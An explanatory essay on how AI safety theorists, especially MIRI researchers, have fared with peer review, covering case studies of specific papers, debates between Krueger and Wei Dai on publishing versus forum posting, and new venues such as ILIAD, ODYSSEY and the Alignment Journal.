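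Outside colleagues can also connect a strange idea to a familiar kind of result. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer take up MIRI's old question of how to make decisions without knowing every logical fact. Abram Demski was at MIRI and the other two were at Carnegie Mellon. Roughly, they require an agent to keep testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and to follow those that yield the rewards they predict. They then prove a folk theorem describing the strategies such agents can settle on when they interact, a kind of result whose purpose game theorists understand even if they have never heard of logical induction.

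### What the staff managed alone

The two strongest papers that MIRI's staff wrote alone went to audiences already interested in logic. The short version of *Logical Induction* had five authors, all affiliated with MIRI. TARK's *Accepted Papers* (2017) lists 39 titles, most of them about knowledge, belief and games. Joseph Halpern, the Cornell computer scientist who was also an investigator on CHAI's first grant, co-wrote four of them. For TARK, Garrabrant and colleagues called their paper "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience". Logicians have long used the term "logical omniscience" for the unrealistic assumption that a reasoner knows everything its beliefs imply, so this audience could see from the new title which of its own problems the paper was about. Garrabrant and colleagues evidently had some idea of what suited the venue without needing an outside co-author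 to tell them.

Andrew Critch published *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* as sole author. Earlier researchers had designed programs that cooperate after checking that the other program is identical, but a trivial change to the code stops them from cooperating. The paper shows that programs can instead cooperate by relying on proofs about each other, even when they have limited time to search for those proofs, as any real program does. A referee in logic can check the theorem without having an opinion about AI risk.

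According to the preprint's submission history, Critch (2016) posted the first version in February 2016, more than three years before the journal put the article online. A doctoral student about to look for a job could seldom wait that long, but MIRI's arrangement made waiting easy.

### Authors who changed institution

People who move between institutions offer another test. They should start publishing in different venues when they change jobs if the employer matters most, or when they gain experience or change subject if those matter more.

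Tom Everitt published at IJCAI, a leading conference, before he joined DeepMind. He wrote the paper with experienced co-authors, who were his supervisor, Hutter, and researchers at DeepMind. After he joined, he switched to causal diagrams and published at more of the large conferences. His first success can't have depended on being employed at DeepMind, although it may well have depended on working with people there.

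Hutter's group was also in touch with MIRI, which reported that the group had released a paper based on results from a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings on MIRI's research problems (MIRI, 2016). So supervised academics were willing to write about subjects that interested MIRI.

Leike moved more often. By the time he presented the grain of truth paper at UAI, he had left Australia for FHI in Oxford, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), so UAI had accepted work that he began under a different employer. Nine years later he returned to the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which spells out definitions and algorithms that the first paper had left implicit. By then Leike was at Anthropic, Taylor was at a research organisation called Median Group, Hutter was at DeepMind as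 well as in Australia, and Cole Wyeth was at the University of Waterloo. The follow-up was still a preprint in August 2025. Journals are slow and one may yet publish it, but the new affiliations had not led to publication in a more prominent venue than UAI.

Critch's venues changed from a logic journal to ICML when he moved from MIRI to Berkeley, although the logic article still listed MIRI as his affiliation a year after he had become CHAI's research scientist. Only the ICML paper, which was about game theory, had Russell's support, but both papers appeared where their subjects would lead one to expect.

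Garrabrant's later work suggests that outside co-authors may not be enough to get a paper into a peer-reviewed venue. *Factored space models*, by Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, develops a theory of cause and effect for variables at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the positions of the objects in it. Its six authors included academics, but a Danish university's research portal lists the December 2024 paper only as a preprint.

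Kosoy and Appel got a paper into COLT, a leading conference on machine learning theory, in 2025 without a senior co-author. Kosoy had earlier written *Optimal Predictors*, the unfinished draft that received very mixed reviews in 2016. She later revised it with Appel under a new title, and MIRI lists it as forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. Their COLT paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), extends a framework that other learning theorists had published two years earlier. It considers an agent that doesn't know the exact probabilities it faces, only a range of possibilities from which an opponent might choose the worst. Authors from MIRI's circle could evidently learn to write for a demanding theoretical conference without a supervisor as co-author. It took Kosoy about ten years from her first draft, and a good supervisor might have shortened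 that considerably.

Critch's article is enough to show that MIRI's staff did not always need an outsider to pass peer review, but single cases like these can't show how much an experienced colleague improves the odds. Even if such a colleague raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 40%, a large effect, researchers would need about 150 submissions with one and 150 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. But MIRI has listed fewer than 100 items in total, of all kinds, since 2014.

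## Whether acceptance is worth its cost to safety theorists

MIRI's staff sometimes got theory papers through peer review without a sponsor or supervisor, though it could take years. Even people who agree on what referees want disagree about whether theorists should spend that time. Much of this debate has taken place on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where many safety theorists post work without formal review.

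### Krueger's case for publishing

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has urged safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses several of his conversations with them into one. The researchers first said they could already talk to everyone they wanted to. Krueger answered that they were missing people they didn't know, and that machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. They then said they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs". That would give nonprofit researchers much the same reason to publish as doctoral students have.

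Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on their subject has to come to them, and someone more skilled is unlikely to show that they are wrong. Some readers found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post. One suggested that people find academic writing boring and therefore exaggerate how burdensome it is. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of not publishing, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

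A commenter who writes for both journals and forums made a stronger argument, that most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The commenter also thought that forum writers can easily believe they are making progress when referees would quickly show that somebody else had already done the work. Specialists did find that some of MIRI's papers repeated earlier work.

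Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* extends the argument to the whole field, claiming that safety researchers have lost scrutiny, variety and public trust by building their own system of training, funding and self-publication. Its main examples come from empirical research. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, ignore academic venues and rediscover existing methods. Other researchers compare studies of scheming AI systems with the ape language research of 50 years ago, and warn that a small circle of authors who expect to find scheming may read too much into what they see. Theorems leave less room for such misreading, but theorists can duplicate existing work as easily as anyone else.

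The article also shows that personal acquaintance can replace publications when people choose colleagues. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants for his team, said that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". A publication record would help the stranger. Skipping peer review saves time for well-connected researchers, but it makes joining them harder for people they don't know.

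Readers of the article disagreed with much of it. One thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond the old circle. Another called academic publishing a waste of effort and thought that any fast-moving field has to be insular. The article's own figures suggest that recruitment is not the main problem, since applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The worry about scrutiny is harder to dismiss. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.)

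### A preprint or a clear post instead

One safety researcher who replied to Krueger works on neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work. This researcher divided the job into working things out, explaining them to other people worried about AI risk, and explaining them to the machine learning community. The researcher thought that, for some projects, getting results into a conference would at least halve progress on the first two, especially if it changed the choice of problem, and that academics such as Krueger and the staff of CHAI were already doing plenty of the third.

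Another objection in the reply was that papers may not reach more people than blog posts. Anyone who can write a conference paper can write a blog post in the same vocabulary in far less time, and machine learning researchers may be just as likely to read it. Those who want something formal that others can cite can post a preprint. The researcher had got to know neuroscientists by writing posts about their work and emailing them for comments. Some academics had said that, apart from close collaborators and referees, nobody else might ever have read their published papers in such detail.

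This is a good answer for someone with a doctorate who is willing to write to strangers. The commenter who had defended publication called the researcher very unusually proactive and thought most people early in their careers would struggle to be taken seriously without some record. Another LessWrong user had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some of them assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, while others could not connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough even to say it was wrong. A preprint helps with the format but also takes work, because moderators of the main preprint server had rejected some hastily converted forum posts.

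The two sides disagreed less about preprints than about conferences. The defender of publication recommended starting with a preprint, because it brings many of the benefits without having to go through review. But preprints get less feedback, which may matter most for theory, because a referee is at least supposed to check a difficult proof that other readers can skip.

### The cost in months

Turner's theorem on power-seeking and the causal incentives work took about two years to go from a first public version to publication, and Critch's article on Löb's theorem took more than three. But authors do other things while they wait, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work acceptance takes.

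Wei Dai, who proposed the updateless decision theory that several MIRI researchers later developed, has described how much work one submission took. As an intern at an industrial laboratory, he found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic method. He spent a month or two writing it up in academic style, with help from a mentor who had been a professor. A leading conference rejected it weeks later, with comments so short he could not tell how to improve the paper, and he thought none of the referees had understood the main idea. His mentor was unsurprised and wanted to discuss where to send it next, but Dai decided to have nothing more to do with academic publishing.

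If writing up, answering referees and revising takes a theorist two months per paper, each paper would have cost MIRI about $42,000 in 2016, when its budget came to about $250,000 for each of its seven technical researchers. That is a large sum, but a theorist would have to publish three papers a year to spend half their working time this way. The claim that conferences can halve research output is therefore most plausible for people who would have to change their subject. Agent foundations researchers were in that position, and what they would lose by abandoning a problem can't be measured in months of work.

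Papers that fit no established speciality can take much longer. Armstrong's paper on anthropic decision theory went to seven journals without success. More recently, journals rejected two economists' paper on extinction risk and economic growth seven times without review. When a journal did send it to referees, one referee objected that the probabilities of catastrophe were subjective and lacked empirical support. The journal rejected the paper, although its main argument, according to one of the economists, did not depend on any particular probability.

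### Open discussion instead of review

Wei Dai, in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, argues that a forum is also better than peer review at picking out good work. On a forum, every specialist can see all the new work in the field, and only one of them has to notice a promising post and point it out to the others. Commenters also risk their reputations because everyone can see what they write, while an anonymous referee can be careless without harming theirs.

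A made-up example shows how strong the first point could be. Suppose 20 specialists see a strange but good idea on a forum, and each has an independent 10% chance of recognizing its value. The chance that at least one does is 88%. If a conference instead sends the idea to three of them and requires two to recognize its value, the chance of acceptance is just under 3%. But forums promote bad ideas in the same way. If each specialist has a 5% chance of falling for a bad idea, the chance that at least one of the 20 recommends it is 64%. A bad recommendation does less harm on a forum than in a journal only if the other specialists read the post and object.

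Online readers may not read a post at all. A LessWrong regular told Dai that posting and getting no response was very discouraging, even when the topic was exciting. Another commenter had published an article after two anonymous referees found important flaws in it, and thought the same people would have ignored it online. Peer review obliges somebody to read the paper. Dai's system works best for authors who already have an audience, as senior figures on LessWrong did.

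Dai disagreed with Krueger mainly about funding. He feared that funders who could not judge real progress would start to rely on papers and citations, and that MIRI would then have to become more academic to compete. Universities never intended their bad incentives and have not managed to remove them, so he thought that a community outside academia should avoid rewarding publication unless it could reward only the publications that did some good. He did not want funders to base grants on forum discussions either, because money would politicize the discussions. He preferred several institutions with different cultures, so that they would not all have the same blind spots.

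A funder can also pay experts to read the work, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI in 2016, but few donors could afford to do this for every applicant. Krueger's proposal would cost donors much less, but it would take up theorists' time and might restrict their choice of problems.

### Routes that need no famous supervisor

Theorists now have more ways to get training, money and formal review without a professor like Russell or a job at DeepMind. Transformer reports that MATS is almost as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS fellows' papers still have to pass ordinary conference review. An unnamed reader replied to the article that most fellows publish at a main conference, and that the rest do work that academics don't find interesting. The reader gave no figures and did not say how many of the papers were theory.

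Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, caters more directly to theorists. According to Udell, it runs a month-long course every other month for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It planned to choose applicants for several further programmes in 2026 by their estimated mathematical strength. This is closer to MIRI's approach than to a university's, because applicants do not need a list of publications.

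Government money is harder to assess. The same unnamed reader credited the UK AI Security Institute with a £15 million grant round intended to involve traditional academics, and said the institute could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Such a grant pays for research but does not get it through peer review. Some of the institute's own researchers have chosen another route. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that members of its alignment team founded a nonprofit called Sequent with people from Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory, because they thought alignment was "not on track".

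Theorists have also set up their own venues. The first ILIAD conference, held in Berkeley in 2024 with about 120 people, had a track on causal incentives led by Tom Everitt, according to *Announcing ILIAD*. Its proceedings contain nine papers. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organisers randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The issue took more than eight months to appear, which they called "silly". They promised a turnaround of two months or less for the next one and offered reviewers about $200 for a useful report, or twice that for an excellent one.

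The 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, accepted a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, a year after he lost his job at MIRI. An agent that follows this theory acts on the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Demski asks when such an agent would choose not to rewrite its own decision-making, even if it could. A decision problem is called fair if it rewards or punishes agents only for what they decide. Roughly, he proves that in certain fair problems the agent has no reason to make changes as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. He also gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

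Daniel Herrmann, one of the reviewers, warned in a public summary reproduced by the Alignment Journal that the formalism was dense, the assumptions were strong and the proofs might be "anticlimactic", but he recommended the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made similar complaints about MIRI's work. ODYSSEY accepted the paper because it valued a clearer concept even without a surprising theorem. But ODYSSEY is small and new, and an acceptance there will mean little to a hiring committee that has never heard of it.

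The Alignment Journal grew out of these conferences and is more ambitious. Its eight senior editors, who decide what to publish, include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. In announcing the board, the journal listed agent foundations and causal inference among the subjects it especially welcomes. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The journal also wants impossibility results and accounts of formalization attempts that failed for a clear reason. Many of the theory papers that were hard to publish elsewhere because they lacked experiments would at least be eligible.

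The journal plans to pay its reviewers. One possible payment schedule starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles for an excellent review, and adds bonuses for speed and for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with a summary, would earn $1,500. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, because they estimate a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. If the payments attract careful specialists, they could solve the problem MIRI had with referees who could not tell what its mathematics was for.

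Authors must post a preprint under their own names before submitting to the journal, so referees can easily find out who wrote a paper. The main AI conferences offer more protection against this, so a famous name could matter more at the journal than at NeurIPS. The journal may also limit how unusual a paper can be. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied under *An Alignment Journal* that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new technical journal. The journal began by inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October, but it had announced no accepted papers when it named its editors.

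The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI runs a broader conference. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second meeting, at UNESCO in Paris in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. AAAI's publishing arm issues the proceedings, which include papers on private language models, benchmarks for public services and American attitudes to AI regulation (AAAI, 2026). Acceptance there may help someone working on policy or applied safety, but the papers' subjects are far from assistance games or logical induction.

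Specialised venues also do not solve the problem Krueger started with. At the London Alignment Workshop 2026, Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical researchers' work. A theorist who publishes only in a journal for theorists will get better reviews but may reach few of the people who build and test AI systems.

### What acceptance tells a reader in 2026

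AI tools have made papers easier to write, which could make acceptance less informative. *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) quotes an essay's claim that the bottleneck in science is moving from doing research to evaluating it. AAAI had 22,977 papers under full review for its 2026 conference, nearly three times as many submissions as in 2021. The whole field has grown, so this increase does not show how many papers AI wrote.

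Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, of which 20 are good, and its referees accept 70% of the good papers and 12.5% of the weaker ones. It accepts 24 papers, of which 14 (58%) are good. If AI then triples the number of weaker papers but adds no good ones, the conference accepts 44 papers, and only 32% are good. If AI also helps researchers write more good papers, acceptance loses less of its value. Better refereeing would also help. If referees accepted weaker papers half as often, 48% of the accepted papers would be good even after the number of weaker submissions tripled.

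AI reviews may provide part of that improvement. The Alignment Journal reports that the AI-written reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference, which gave no score or recommendation, cost less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the largest advantages in finding technical errors, raising new points and suggesting better presentation. However, the AI was weak at judging novelty and significance. 49% of reviewers said that it had missed things a person would catch, and only 14% said that it had changed their evaluation.

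As proofs become easier to check, readers will depend less on conferences to confirm that a theorem is correct, and authors can have much of the checking done before they submit. Readers will still want to know whether the theorem is worth their time. A report that was best at finding errors would have been little help to the IJCAI referees who could not see what problem MIRI's mathematics solved.
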